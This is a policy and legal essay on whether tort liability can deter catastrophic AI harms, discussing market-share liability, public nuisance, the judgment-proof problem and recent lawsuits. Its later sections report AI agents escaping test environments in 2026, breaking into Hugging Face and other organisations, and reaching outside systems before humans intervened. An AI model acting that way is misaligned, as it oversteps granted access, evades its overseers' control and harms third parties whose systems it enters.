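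Like most people affected by a systemic failure, Delta's passengers had no contract with the company involved, and many had probably never heard of CrowdStrike. A group of airline passengers sued CrowdStrike over their costs and over the stress and physical injuries they suffered while stranded. In June 2025 a federal judge dismissed the case because the Airline Deregulation Act blocks state-law claims related to airline services, according to a CrowdStrike press release (2025). An appeals court panel also ruled against the passengers, who in June 2026 asked the full court to reconsider (Chiem, 2026, *Flyers Ask Full 5th Circ. To Rehear CrowdStrike IT Outage Suit*). In September one of them asked the US Supreme Court to take the case (Curley, 2026, *Flyer Says Justices Must Hear CrowdStrike Tech-Outage Suit*).

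Investors reacted to CrowdStrike's outage faster than the courts did. The company's share price fell 32% in 11 days, erasing $25 billion of market value, according to Newsmax's *CrowdStrike Defeats Lawsuit Over Major Outage* (2026). Shareholders sued, alleging that the company had hidden its poor testing. A judge dismissed their case in January 2026 but allowed them to amend it. The business recovered quickly, and CRN reported that its results had beaten expectations in every quarter since the outage.

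### Dividing the bill by market share

Courts have sometimes relaxed their rules on proving who caused a harm when applying them strictly would have left thousands of people uncompensated. From the 1940s to 1971, American doctors prescribed the drug DES to prevent miscarriages, and years later some of the women's daughters developed cancer. About 200 companies had made DES, and few daughters could find out whose pills their mothers had taken. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's highest court let a daughter sue the makers of a substantial share of the DES on the market. Each would pay damages in proportion to its market share unless it could prove that it had not made her mother's pills.

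Suppose a daughter's damages are $1 million and she sues three companies that sold 40%, 25% and 15% of the DES. They owe her $400,000, $250,000 and $150,000, or $800,000 in all. She does not recover the other $200,000, because the court later clarified that defendants need not cover the shares of companies that were not sued.

Under the rule, a company may have to pay for harm from pills it didn't make, but over many cases its payments roughly match the harm it caused. If 1,000 daughters each have damages of $1 million, a company with 40% of the market probably made the pills in about 400 of their cases. It pays each daughter $400,000, or $400 million in total, which is roughly the harm it did. In 1989, New York went further and made a company pay according to its share of the national market even if it could prove that it had not sold the pills in question.

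Market-share liability would be easy to apply to AI in one respect, because three developers supply most of the models that businesses use online. But DES was the same drug whoever made it, while AI models differ in how readily they help criminals. Suppose developer A has 75% of the market and its model refuses 99% of criminal requests, while developer B has 25% and its model refuses only half. If criminals send 10,000 requests in proportion to market share, A's model answers 75 of its 7,500 and B's answers 1,250 of its 2,500. B's model would have helped with about 94% of the crimes, but B would pay only a quarter of the damages, and A would pay the rest despite far better safeguards.

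In 2001, New York's highest court refused to divide liability among handgun makers by market share, for similar reasons. Guns are not identical, and their makers had marketed them in ways that created different degrees of risk. The method would suit a case where several developers' models made the same mistake and nobody could tell which one the victim had used. Kim and colleagues' finding that models tend to choose the same wrong answers makes such a case more plausible.

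### Suing on behalf of the public

A government can avoid some of the difficulty of tracing individual injuries by suing for public nuisance, a legal claim against someone who unreasonably interferes with a right that everybody shares, such as the use of a road or a clean river. Thousands of American state and local governments used it against companies that made or sold opioid painkillers. They asked the companies to pay for ending the epidemic, for example by funding treatment, and did not have to show whose pills had addicted which patient.

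Judges disagreed about whether public nuisance law could be used to recover damages for harm from opioid sales. In 2019 a judge in Oklahoma ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $465 million. The state's highest court reversed the order in 2021, holding that public nuisance law did not cover making and selling a lawful product. In 2022 another judge ordered three pharmacy chains to pay about $650 million to two Ohio counties, but Ohio's highest court decided in 2024 that the state's product liability statute ruled out such claims.

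The governments nonetheless collected far more in settlements than these judgments were worth. Johnson & Johnson and the three largest drug distributors agreed to pay up to $26 billion, because fighting thousands of cases would have been expensive and losing even some of them might have cost more. State officials could threaten AI developers with similar lawsuits after a wave of AI-assisted fraud. But the money from such settlements goes mainly to governments rather than victims, and the threat works only while courts remain undecided or sympathetic, because a company has little reason to settle once the law is clearly against the claim.

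### Climate change and partial responsibility

Climate suits have tried to make companies pay for part of a worldwide harm. Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a farmer and mountain guide, lives in a Peruvian city below a swollen glacial lake. In 2015 he sued the German energy company RWE, which had produced an estimated 0.47% of the world's industrial greenhouse gas emissions. He asked it to pay the same percentage of the cost of protecting the city from a flood, about €17,000 of roughly €3.6 million.

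In *Lliuya v. RWE* (2025), a German appeals court rejected Lliuya's claim because its experts put the chance of a flood reaching his house within 30 years at about 1%. But the court said that a large emitter could in principle be liable for its share of such a danger. Dividing responsibility by emissions avoids the problem that arises with handguns and AI models, whose risks vary by maker, because a ton of carbon dioxide causes the same warming whoever emits it.

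American climate plaintiffs have made less progress. State and local governments have been suing oil companies for nine years, but no case had reached trial by September 2026, according to Climate Solutions News' *Supreme Court to Open Term With Climate Liability Case* (2026). In the leading case, the city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued ExxonMobil and Suncor Energy in 2018 for public nuisance and other wrongs, alleging that the companies misled the public about the dangers of fossil fuels and should pay for part of the damage from fires, floods and drought. Colorado's highest court let the suit continue in May 2025, and the companies took it to the US Supreme Court, which heard arguments on October 5, 2026.

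Boulder's lawyer told the justices that the suit would make the companies bear part of the costs of their activities, which is also Weil's reason for wanting AI developers to pay. According to Aspen Public Radio's *Supreme Court hears Boulder climate case* (2026), the companies' lawyer warned that allowing such suits could let some 90,000 local governments make energy policy by asking juries for catastrophic damages. Several conservative justices seemed to agree that federal law should govern pollution that crosses state lines. Justice Elena Kagan asked whether the suits over tobacco and opioids should have been blocked too, according to Woodruff's *Will Boulder's climate lawsuit proceed?* (2026). The companies' lawyer answered that tobacco had injured consumers much more directly.

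Justice Samuel Alito withdrew from the case, so the other eight justices could split evenly, which would leave Colorado's ruling in place. They could also decide that the case is not ready for review because no trial has taken place. A broad ruling for the companies could end more than two dozen similar suits. *How 3 Pending Cases May Reshape State GHG Liability Rules* (Andrée, Christensen and Paul, 2026) reports that the decision was still pending on November 20, and that two federal courts had by then struck down a New York law that charges oil companies for climate damage. That law would have spared the state from proving its case in a lawsuit.

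A ruling based on federal pollution law would not directly affect AI. But Chief Justice John Roberts suggested that if Boulder won, a local government in every state would file a copy of its suit, and the same could happen with any product used nationwide.

### Is AI harm easier to trace than carbon?

Weil prefers liability to a tax partly because he expects harm from AI to be more concentrated and easier to trace than harm from carbon emissions, though not perfectly so. The CrowdStrike outage supports him on tracing, since the company responsible was never in doubt, and AI agents that keep logs would give courts better evidence than they have for carbon emissions. His argument is weaker for crimes, because a thief who runs a downloaded model on his own computer leaves no record with the model's developer.

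The outage also shows that tracing may not be the main obstacle. Delta and the passengers knew whom to sue, but a contract, the economic loss rule and a federal statute stood in their way. Weil's plan deals mostly with how much a developer pays once it is liable, and strict liability would not by itself remove any of these barriers.

Weil concedes that tort law cannot handle what he calls "legally noncompensable" harms, including political disinformation and election interference. In *The limits of liability* (2024), he adds structural harms and harms at the end of a very long causal chain, which he says may need other policies. Van der Merwe and colleagues name one such policy, requiring developers to take precautions against election interference whether or not anyone could sue.

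Some legal scholars think the existing rules will be adequate. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that general principles of tort, contract and criminal law have handled new technology before, and that laws written for a specific technology tend to be brittle and to favor large companies. *Sindell* is good evidence that judges can adapt old rules without waiting for a legislature. But judges adopted the economic loss rule and the limit in *Strauss* deliberately, to keep liability within bounds, and they would have the same reason to apply them to an AI failure that hurt millions of people.

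Plaintiffs' prospects would therefore differ greatly among the five routes to worldwide harm:

| Route | Could a plaintiff show who caused it? | Was it foreseeable and closely enough connected? | Would the law compensate the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same flaw in every copy | Usually, if records show the error in each case. Not if the flaw only raises a common risk slightly. | Probably, for known kinds of error | Yes for injuries. Mostly no for lost income. |
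| Agents that react to one another | Rarely, because each agent may have acted reasonably | More easily as public warnings accumulate | Mostly no, because the losses are largely financial |
| Failure or attack through infrastructure | Often for an accident. After an attack, the developer can say another model would have served. | Uncertain, since states differ on misuse and judges may limit who can sue | Yes in principle for injuries and damaged equipment. Mostly no for lost sales. |
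| A slow loss of human influence | No, because it results from many separate lawful choices | No | No recognized injury |
| A sudden loss of control | Probably, if one system is responsible and its records survive | Probably, because developers have warned of it | Yes for injuries and property damage, while courts still function and the developer can pay |

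## Can damages deter a loss larger than the company?

A plaintiff can prove that a developer's carelessness harmed her, win damages, and still go unpaid because the developer has run out of money. Suppose a court orders a developer with $5 billion to pay $200 billion. The victims share $5 billion, and the owners lose the same amount as they would from a $5 billion judgment. Owners who know this in advance have no financial reason to care whether their worst accident would do $5 billion or $200 billion of harm.

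### What a judgment-proof company spends on care

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out how this affects a company under strict liability. The calculation resembles the one in his comparison of lawsuits and safety rules, except that every victim sues. The company chooses how much to spend on care, x. If p(x) is the chance of an accident at that level of care, L the loss and A the company's assets, the company minimizes

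x + p(x) × min(L, A)

A company counts only the smaller of the loss L and its assets A, while society would count all of L. Once L exceeds A, a safeguard is worth only A/L as much to the company as to society. Removing a 1% chance of a $200 billion loss is worth $2 billion to society, but $50 million to a company with $5 billion in assets.

Ramakrishnan gives figures for such a company in a footnote. Without any precautions, its model has a 2% chance of causing $200 billion in damage. A $10 million safety program would cut the chance to 1%, a $50 million program to 0.5%, and a $200 million program to 0.1%. Adding the price of each program to the expected loss gives these totals:

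| Safety program | Remaining chance of disaster | Expected cost to the company | Expected cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

The company would choose the $10 million program, although the $200 million program would leave society $1.61 billion better off.

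A richer company would choose a more expensive program. Replacing the $10 million program with the $50 million one costs an extra $40 million and cuts the risk by half a percentage point, which is worthwhile only if the company has more than $8 billion to lose. Moving up to the $200 million program costs another $150 million and cuts the risk by 0.4 percentage points, which is worthwhile only if the company has more than $37.5 billion to lose. A company with less than $1 billion to lose would not buy even the cheapest program.

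The company therefore doesn't need $200 billion to make the right choice here, partly because the example offers only three programs. If it could buy care in small steps, it would buy less than is best for society whenever its assets were smaller than the loss.

Shavell points out that a judgment-proof company also takes on too many risky activities. Suppose releasing the model would earn the company $300 million and benefit nobody else. Even with the best program, the expected cost to society is $400 million, so the company should not release the model. But with the $10 million program, the company expects to gain $240 million from the release. If a regulator required the $200 million program, the company would still expect to gain $95 million. Safety rules, like damages, can therefore fail to prevent the release, because a company that obeys a rule does not pay for the remaining risk.

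The company also would not want to insure against the whole loss. At a 1% risk, a fair premium for $200 billion of cover would be $2 billion, and 97.5% of that premium would pay for harm the company could otherwise leave uncompensated. This is one reason proposals for catastrophe insurance make it compulsory.

The formula leaves out a complication that Trout takes from the economist T. Randolph Beard. A company that might go bankrupt buys precautions partly with money that its victims would otherwise receive, so the precautions cost it less than their full price. In theory, it might take too much care. But the effect is small when accidents are rare. In Ramakrishnan's example, it lowers the company's expected costs by at most $250,000.

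### Why negligence may work better near insolvency

A company that takes reasonable care owes no damages under negligence law, whereas under strict liability care only makes ruin less likely. Companies therefore gain more from taking care under negligence, and Shavell showed that they take proper care at a lower level of wealth than they would under strict liability.

Suppose courts would accept the $50 million program as reasonable care. The company with $5 billion would then choose that program, because it would pay $50 million and face no damages, compared with the $60 million it expects to lose in total with the $10 million program. Any company with more than $4 billion would do the same. Under strict liability, a company would need more than $8 billion to make that choice.

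Ramakrishnan says a negligence rule would also give this company a significant incentive to adopt the $200 million program, but on his figures the incentive is too small to change its decision. The program costs $190 million more than the $10 million program the company would otherwise choose, and escaping all liability is worth at most $50 million to the company. If courts accepted nothing less than the $200 million program, only a company with more than $30 billion would comply.

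Courts could therefore get more care from the company with $5 billion by requiring less. If they required the $50 million program, the company would adopt it and the risk would fall from 1% to 0.5%, but if they required the $200 million program, the company would not comply and the risk would stay at 1%.

The argument for negligence is stronger when each of a company's options risks a disaster that would ruin it. In another of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer with less than $1 trillion can release a model in a way that has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, or in a more profitable way that has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion. Under strict liability, it loses everything in either disaster, so it takes the more profitable option. Under negligence, choosing the safer release might convince a jury that the developer had been careful. For a developer with $500 billion, raising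 the chance of winning that case by 10 percentage points is worth 1% × 10% × $500 billion, or $500 million.

Ramakrishnan also thinks a negligence standard would give cautious people inside the company more influence. A chief lawyer could tell the executives that following the best testing practices might save the company after a disaster. Under strict liability this would be false, and he fears that executives and programmers would make more decisions without the lawyers.

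This assumes that juries would not find a careful company liable. If they found the company with $5 billion liable in two out of five cases despite its $50 million program, its expected damages would be $10 million and its total cost $60 million, no better than with the cheapest program. Juries that have just heard evidence of $200 billion in damage might well be that severe.

Theorists also disagree about whether strict liability or negligence is the better rule. Shavell assumed that care takes effort rather than money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that if care costs money, as safety researchers and computing time do, strict liability leads to more care than negligence. In Ramakrishnan's example, the company's choices stay the same when it pays for care out of its assets, because the chance of a disaster is so small. Whether care takes effort or money matters more for frequent accidents.

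Under negligence, the victims of a careful company receive nothing. But in a disaster this large, they would receive only 2.5 cents per dollar of harm under strict liability, so negligence would leave them just a little worse off.

### When a company faces ruin anyway

In bankruptcy, a company's owners lose its future profits as well as its current assets. Trout takes this point from the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric. If the company with $5 billion also expected future profits worth $35 billion today, its owners would have $40 billion to lose and would want the $200 million program.

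A company's wish to survive protects the public only if damages are the main threat to it. Evans and Gilpatric found that a company whose main danger is a huge damages claim may take more care than society needs. If the main danger is poor sales, the company takes less care than its assets alone would suggest, because money spent on safety brings it closer to failure.

A company close to ruin may prefer a bad gamble. Suppose a developer has $3.5 billion and must repay its lenders $4 billion next year. If it works carefully and earns nothing more, the lenders will take everything. If it rushes out a new model, it has a 20% chance of ending the year with $10 billion and an 80% chance of ending with nothing.

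On average, the gamble turns $3.5 billion into $2 billion. But the owners keep $6 billion if it succeeds and lose nothing extra if it fails, so they expect to gain $1.2 billion. If the rushed model also had a 1% chance of causing a disaster, the threat of damages would reduce that expected gain by only about $12 million.

Trout thinks the AI startups are more afraid of falling behind their rivals than of a rare disaster, because they spend heavily and depend on investors who expect rapid growth. He cites studies in which companies with low profit margins had less safe products or more workplace injuries. Those results fit the theory, but a company that cannot afford better equipment would show the same pattern without deliberately taking risks.

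### Evidence from Texas oil wells

The judgment-proof effect is easiest to see in industries with many companies of different sizes, such as oil and gas drilling, where a bankrupt driller can leave the public with a polluted site. In 2001, a new Texas law required drillers to buy private insurance for damage beyond what their own assets could cover. In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) studied how the industry responded.

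If small drillers had been taking risks because bankruptcy protected them, the rule should have changed their behavior a lot and had little effect on large drillers, which could already pay for most of the damage they might do. Over the next two years, small drillers' violations of water-protection rules fell noticeably, while large drillers' showed no meaningful change, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019).

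Insurers set each premium according to the driller's finances and safety record. Many small drillers cut production, and those with the worst records left the market. Boomhower found that most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better environmental records. Some expensive drilling, which may have done more harm than good, ended altogether.

The improvement in Texas drilling is good evidence that companies with little to lose had been taking risks at other people's expense, but it is weaker evidence about frontier AI. Texas insurers were pricing familiar accidents, and part of the improvement came from bad drillers closing down. In AI, a similar rule might close small developers and move their business to the few large ones, whose models are usually the most capable.

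Companies can also avoid liability by selling or giving away the asset that creates it. The owner of an exhausted oil or gas well is supposed to seal it, which typically costs $20,000 to $180,000, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*. Suppose a well will earn another $30,000 and then cost $100,000 to seal. A large company that keeps it will lose $70,000. A company that expects to be bankrupt before the well must be sealed would gain $30,000, so both benefit if the large company gives it the well.

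Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman found sales that fit this pattern in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*. Low-revenue wells were especially likely to pass to companies with lower revenue. The wells produced similar amounts after a sale, but the new owners were less likely to seal them. The 2001 rule did not end the problem in Texas. IEEFA, an energy research institute, reports that the state's estimated bill for sealing abandoned wells is still growing because the wells are becoming more numerous, deeper and more expensive to seal.

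An AI developer could similarly try to limit its liability by putting a dangerous project into a separate company with few assets. Shavell suggests extending liability to those who control the company that caused the harm, such as a parent company. This helps only if they have enough money of their own and can influence what the company does.

### What developers could pay

Trout asked in 2025 whether AI developers could pay $20 billion in damages, roughly the largest amount insurers could cover. He thought Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. He expected the same bill to bankrupt many smaller startups, such as Mistral and Cohere. He was less sure about Anthropic, then valued at about $60 billion, and OpenAI, valued at $300 billion. They might not have had the cash, but their investors might have provided it.

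He concludes, to his own surprise, that being judgment-proof is not the industry's main problem, although he treated it as the main one in 2024. He does not think Sam Altman or Elon Musk would run their companies much differently if they had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents, because the race for customers matters more to them.

In Ramakrishnan's example, a company worth $37.5 billion would choose the best safety program. OpenAI's $300 billion valuation was eight times that, and a developer worth $1.4 trillion would be even further above it.

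But a valuation is what investors think future profits are worth, and much of it could disappear before a court awarded damages. Trout notes that a startup's main assets are its algorithms, its brand and its employees' knowledge, which are hard to sell in a bankruptcy. The employees could also leave for a competitor, since California does not enforce noncompete agreements. When OpenAI's board tried to remove Altman in 2023, more than 700 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft.

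Suppose a developer worth $500 billion causes $200 billion of harm, and the news alone cuts its value to $100 billion as customers, employees and investors leave. A court could take at most that $100 billion, so the victims would recover no more than half of their losses. The owners would lose all $500 billion, which gives them a strong reason to be careful. But $400 billion of that loss would have happened without tort law, so the threat of damages adds at most $100 billion.

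Damages add more deterrence if customers stay with a company after it causes harm, because the company then has more left for a court to take. CrowdStrike's share price fell by a third after its outage, but the business recovered within months. A developer whose customers had no good alternative might recover too. If the government rescued the developer, however, its owners would lose less.

Even a company with only $100 billion to lose would choose the $200 million program in Ramakrishnan's example. But $100 billion would be far too little if the possible loss were $5 trillion. Cutting the chance of such a disaster from 0.1% to 0.05% is worth $2.5 billion to society, but only $50 million to a company that would lose $100 billion if it happened. Damages therefore become too weak a deterrent for the richest developers when possible losses reach hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars,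 and for a small startup at much smaller losses.

Ramakrishnan expects dangerous capabilities to spread to more developers, including some outside the United States, so small companies may soon matter more. He cites Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's April 2026 prediction that within 18 months, open-source Chinese models would match the hacking abilities of Anthropic's newest model. A company that gives its model away and has little revenue would have few assets for a court to take.

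### A loss that nobody could pay for

Damages of any size would be an inadequate deterrent against human extinction. At the valuation used in Weil's example, the loss would be $80 quadrillion. Even if a developer's owners stood to lose $1.4 trillion, a safeguard against extinction would be worth about 57,000 times as much to humanity as to them.

That still overstates what tort law contributes, because no court would survive to take the $1.4 trillion. The owners would lose their company and their lives whether or not the law made them liable. In Shavell's formula, the amount a court could collect is zero, however much the company was worth the day before. Fear of death gives the owners a reason to be careful, but it leads them to consider only their own lives and perhaps their families', when everyone's life is at risk.

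A charge can deter a loss larger than the company only if the company pays it before the loss occurs, as it would under Trout's fee on training runs or Weil's punitive damages after a near miss. Ordinary liability might also help indirectly. Trout argues that if smaller catastrophes and existential ones have related causes, preventing the smaller ones will help prevent the existential ones. For instance, a developer that feared a $10 billion judgment might invest in tests for models that evade human control, and those tests might also catch a model that could cause far greater harm.

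## Do smaller accidents come first, become known and reach court?

If a catastrophe would be too large for anyone to pay for, liability can reduce the risk mainly through lawsuits over smaller accidents that come first. For this to work, such an accident has to happen, people have to find out who caused it, and somebody has to sue and win. Suppose a dangerous system has a 90% chance of doing some smaller harm first, a third of such harms become known, and one in five of the known ones ends in a judgment. The chance that the developer pays is then 0.9 × 1/3 × 1/5, or 6%, so a near-miss charge of $2 billion would cost it $120 million on average.

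### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in a break-in at Hugging Face during a test. Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions between July 9 and 13, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The agents opened five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the kind of test they were taking. Hugging Face found no effect on its other customers' models or data, but it still had to contain and investigate the attack. Jacobs reports in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* that commercial AI tools refused to analyze the attackers' code, so Hugging Face used a freely available model.

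Hugging Face made the break-in public on July 16, three days after the last recorded action, and OpenAI announced its role on July 21. That was quick, but according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. A hospital or a town council might have taken much longer to notice an attack.

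Anthropic reviewed its own tests after OpenAI's announcement and found that its models had broken into three real organizations. A harmful software package from one model ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic disclosed the breaches on July 30, at least three months after the earliest tests in April. Before the review, an organization that had noticed an intruder would probably not have known whom to blame.

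California alleges that OpenAI models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. It also alleges that OpenAI agents got into foreign government databases holding sensitive health information. OpenAI said in October that it had notified the organizations affected.

The public has heard about only some of these incidents. California alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 cases of losing control of its agents by mid-November, although it had told state investigators about more than 80. Many of those may have been trivial, and the figure is not a count of successful attacks.

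### Who sued, and who did not

Hugging Face had the clearest claim and chose not to pursue it. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said his company of about 200 people had neither the resources nor the wish for a long legal fight with a leading AI developer, according to the Russian-language report *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026). He asked OpenAI for a full record of what its agents had done and for $100 million in computing power for research on defenses. OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either request when Jacobs wrote.

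A tort suit might also have been harder to win than it seems. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that repeatedly enters a company's database and damages nothing, but forces the company to spend heavily to investigate. Ordinary tort law gives the company no remedy, so a court that wanted to help would have to create a new duty by borrowing from the federal law against hacking. Hugging Face could avoid some of this difficulty by suing under California's computer crime statute, which lets a computer's owner claim losses from unauthorized access.

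A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI under that statute on September 29. The suit relies on the state's new law against blaming an AI system's autonomy, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). LASST wants a court order that would keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's computers and change how the company develops AI. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

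LASST's case is weakest on whether LASST itself was injured, because it does not claim that the agents entered its computers. It says it had to divert resources from its normal work to explain the incident to regulators and the public (ABC News, *AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). California's highest court accepted this kind of diversion as an injury in a 2023 unfair-competition case, but the US Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in a federal case in 2024.

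A state does not have this problem. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI on November 16 for unfair competition and public nuisance, a claim that governments also used over opioids. He wants a court to change OpenAI's practices and take any profits from the alleged misconduct. He also wants civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. These could total as much as $400,000 if the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, or $88 million if it counted each of the 17,600 actions at Hugging Face. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major AI developer has found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. No court has ruled on either suit.

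The break-in had effects before any court acted. By the end of September, OpenAI had postponed releasing its newest model because of security concerns, and senators from both parties were calling for new liability rules, as Grande reported. Public alarm over a near miss can therefore be enough to make companies and lawmakers more careful. But the alarm did not prevent another incident on September 20, when an agent in a training run reached an outside chatbot after OpenAI had strengthened its security. California alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes, yet the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in.

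### Near-miss damages for Hugging Face

Estimating what Weil's punitive damages would have cost OpenAI requires assumed figures, because nobody has published Hugging Face's losses and the $100 million was a request for help. Suppose Hugging Face sued and proved $5 million in losses, half of the $10 million in compensable harm the tests caused in total. Suppose the jury also found that testing these models with the safeguards OpenAI had in place carried a 0.1% chance of a $1 trillion attack on essential services. The expected uninsurable harm would be $1 billion. Because Hugging Face suffered half of the compensable harm, it would receive half of the $1 billion, or $500 million, in punitive damages on top of its $5 million.

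That is 100 times its compensation. Under the Supreme Court's single-digit guideline, it could expect about $45 million.

The award should also depend on whether the same precautions would prevent both the break-in and the catastrophe. According to Jacobs, some security researchers blame the break-in on a badly configured test environment. Fixing that environment would not change how the models behave elsewhere. If halving the risk of such break-ins reduced the catastrophic risk by only 10%, and the court scaled the award down to match, Hugging Face would receive $100 million in punitive damages.

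The rest of OpenAI's response suggests a closer connection, though. OpenAI said it would isolate its tests better, restrict internet access and monitor its agents more closely, all of which would plausibly help against a larger loss of control. It also called the attack a "warning shot" for the world, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), and a plaintiff could quote that to a jury.

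Under existing law, Hugging Face would have to prove recklessness to get any punitive damages. California alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had already escaped. Ignoring such signs might be reckless, while missing them might only be careless.

Weil's plan would also have given Hugging Face a better reason to sue. A company with 200 employees might well avoid a long lawsuit over $5 million, but it would probably reconsider if $500 million were at stake. Weil suggests that part of the punitive damages go to an AI safety fund. This would weaken the incentive to sue, so lawmakers would have to leave victims enough to make suing worthwhile.

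### The chatbot cases

Suits over chatbots have gone further, because each involves an identifiable person, a serious injury and a known company. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in October 2024, eight months after her 14-year-old son killed himself following long conversations with one of its chatbots. In May 2025 the judge let most of the case go ahead and held that the chatbot was a product, so she could pursue product liability claims. The defendants agreed to settle in January 2026 without publishing the terms.

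Adam Raine's family sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that the company moved up the release of GPT-4o to beat Google by one day and squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week, and that its chief executive overruled staff who wanted more time. OpenAI defended its testing and answered that Adam had been mentally ill before he used the model. A jury would have to decide whether OpenAI was careless and whether its carelessness caused his death.

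Many similar suits followed. Ramakrishnan lists seven filed against OpenAI in California on one day in November 2025. In another suit, First County Bank alleges that ChatGPT encouraged a man's delusion that his mother was plotting against him, and that he then killed her. The bank also alleges that Microsoft approved the model's release knowing that OpenAI had cut the testing short. By November 2026, at least eight states were suing OpenAI over harm to children and dangerous advice to adults, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

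Plaintiffs have also begun to sue over other kinds of harm. In *St. Clair v. X.AI*, a woman alleges that a chatbot altered photographs to show her in sexually explicit poses. She sued only the chatbot's developer, not the users who had asked for the images. Stone (2026) notes in *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* that she combines ordinary product liability claims with less common ones, such as invasion of privacy and intentional infliction of emotional distress.

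The companies changed their products while these cases were pending. OpenAI introduced parental controls about a month after the Raine family sued, and in November 2025 Character Technologies stopped letting minors hold open-ended conversations with its chatbots. The suits probably contributed, but federal regulators and senators were also investigating, and California had just passed a law on companion chatbots. It is therefore impossible to say how much of the change came from the threat of damages.

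### What the chatbot cases say about larger dangers

When a chatbot encourages a suicide or an agent escapes from a test, the system does something its developer did not want and failed to prevent. The question for Weil's approach is whether the same precautions would help with both. A filter that recognizes suicidal messages could save many lives but would not stop an agent from attacking a power company. Finishing the safety evaluation before release might reduce both risks. A jury finding that OpenAI had rushed GPT-4o to market would be evidence of how the company handles dangers in general, while a verdict about a missing filter would provide very little such evidence.

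None of the cases has produced such a verdict so far, and a company that settles with one family learns only what that kind of injury costs.

The ruling in Garcia's case, the most important so far, might not apply to a loss of control. Ramakrishnan explains that product liability covers only products that a company sells or otherwise distributes. The models that broke into Hugging Face were in a test, and one of them had not been released to anyone. A thief could also steal an unreleased model and use it to kill people. In both cases the victims would have to rely on negligence or a statute, even if every state followed that ruling.

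The chatbot cases show that a developer can face dozens of lawsuits within two years of the first. They also give lawyers and judges practice with evidence such as records of conversations and pre-release testing. That experience would help with a larger accident if someone survived it and could sue.

### How the fear of lawsuits discourages testing

Liability could also make warnings rarer by giving developers a reason not to look for danger. If a company tests its product and finds a risk, the results may help future plaintiffs prove that the product caused an injury. They also show that the company knew of the danger, which can expose it to punitive damages.

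Suppose a test would reveal a flaw that has a 10% chance of causing $100 million in harm, and that repairing it would cost $8 million. The expected harm is $10 million, so the repair is worth making. A developer that runs the test will probably make the repair, since leaving a known flaw in place would risk punitive damages. But if juries hold developers liable for flaws they didn't know about only half the time, a developer that never runs the test expects to pay $5 million. It saves $3 million by not testing, plus the price of the test.

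Companies that make cars, chemicals or consumer goods are also tempted to stay ignorant of their products' dangers, but regulators can require them to test their products or report dangers. Ramakrishnan argues that AI developers have more to gain from ignorance because no comparable system of regulation covers them, although state laws on safety plans and incident reports have begun to narrow the difference.

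Strict liability would remove the advantage in this example, because the developer would expect to pay $10 million whatever it knew. Ramakrishnan thinks it would be at best a partial solution, because juries would still award more to people injured by a company that knew of the danger. Strict liability would also give companies more reason to avoid evidence that their models caused the harm, since causation would be the main thing a victim had to prove.

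He gives the example of a developer deciding whether to publish a model for anyone to download. If the developer keeps the model on its own computers, it can log what users do, and those logs could later connect the model to a cyberattack. If it publishes the model, victims may never be able to prove that the attackers used it. Strict liability therefore gives the developer an incentive to choose the more dangerous release. Negligence creates the same incentive, but it also lets a jury decide that publishing the model was careless.

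### What happened after data breaches

Some of the best evidence that lawsuits discourage investigation comes from cyberattacks. American law protects confidential communications between client and lawyer (privilege) from disclosure, along with much of the work lawyers do to prepare for a lawsuit. After a data breach, companies often have their lawyers hire the investigators, hoping to keep the findings from plaintiffs.

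*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on more than 60 interviews with lawyers, insurers and technical specialists. It found that lawyers often told investigators not to write a full report or recommend improvements, and limited who inside the company could learn the findings. Lawyers had good reason to fear that plaintiffs would obtain these reports. In 2020, a federal judge ordered the bank Capital One to give plaintiffs a report on its data breach. The precautions kept information not only from plaintiffs but also from the engineers responsible for preventing further attacks.

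Interviews can show that a practice exists, but not how many later breaches it caused. AI developers may also behave differently, because they need to understand their models' failures to sell better models. Still, a developer that expected to be sued every time a model escaped from a test would have the same reason to let its lawyers run the investigation.

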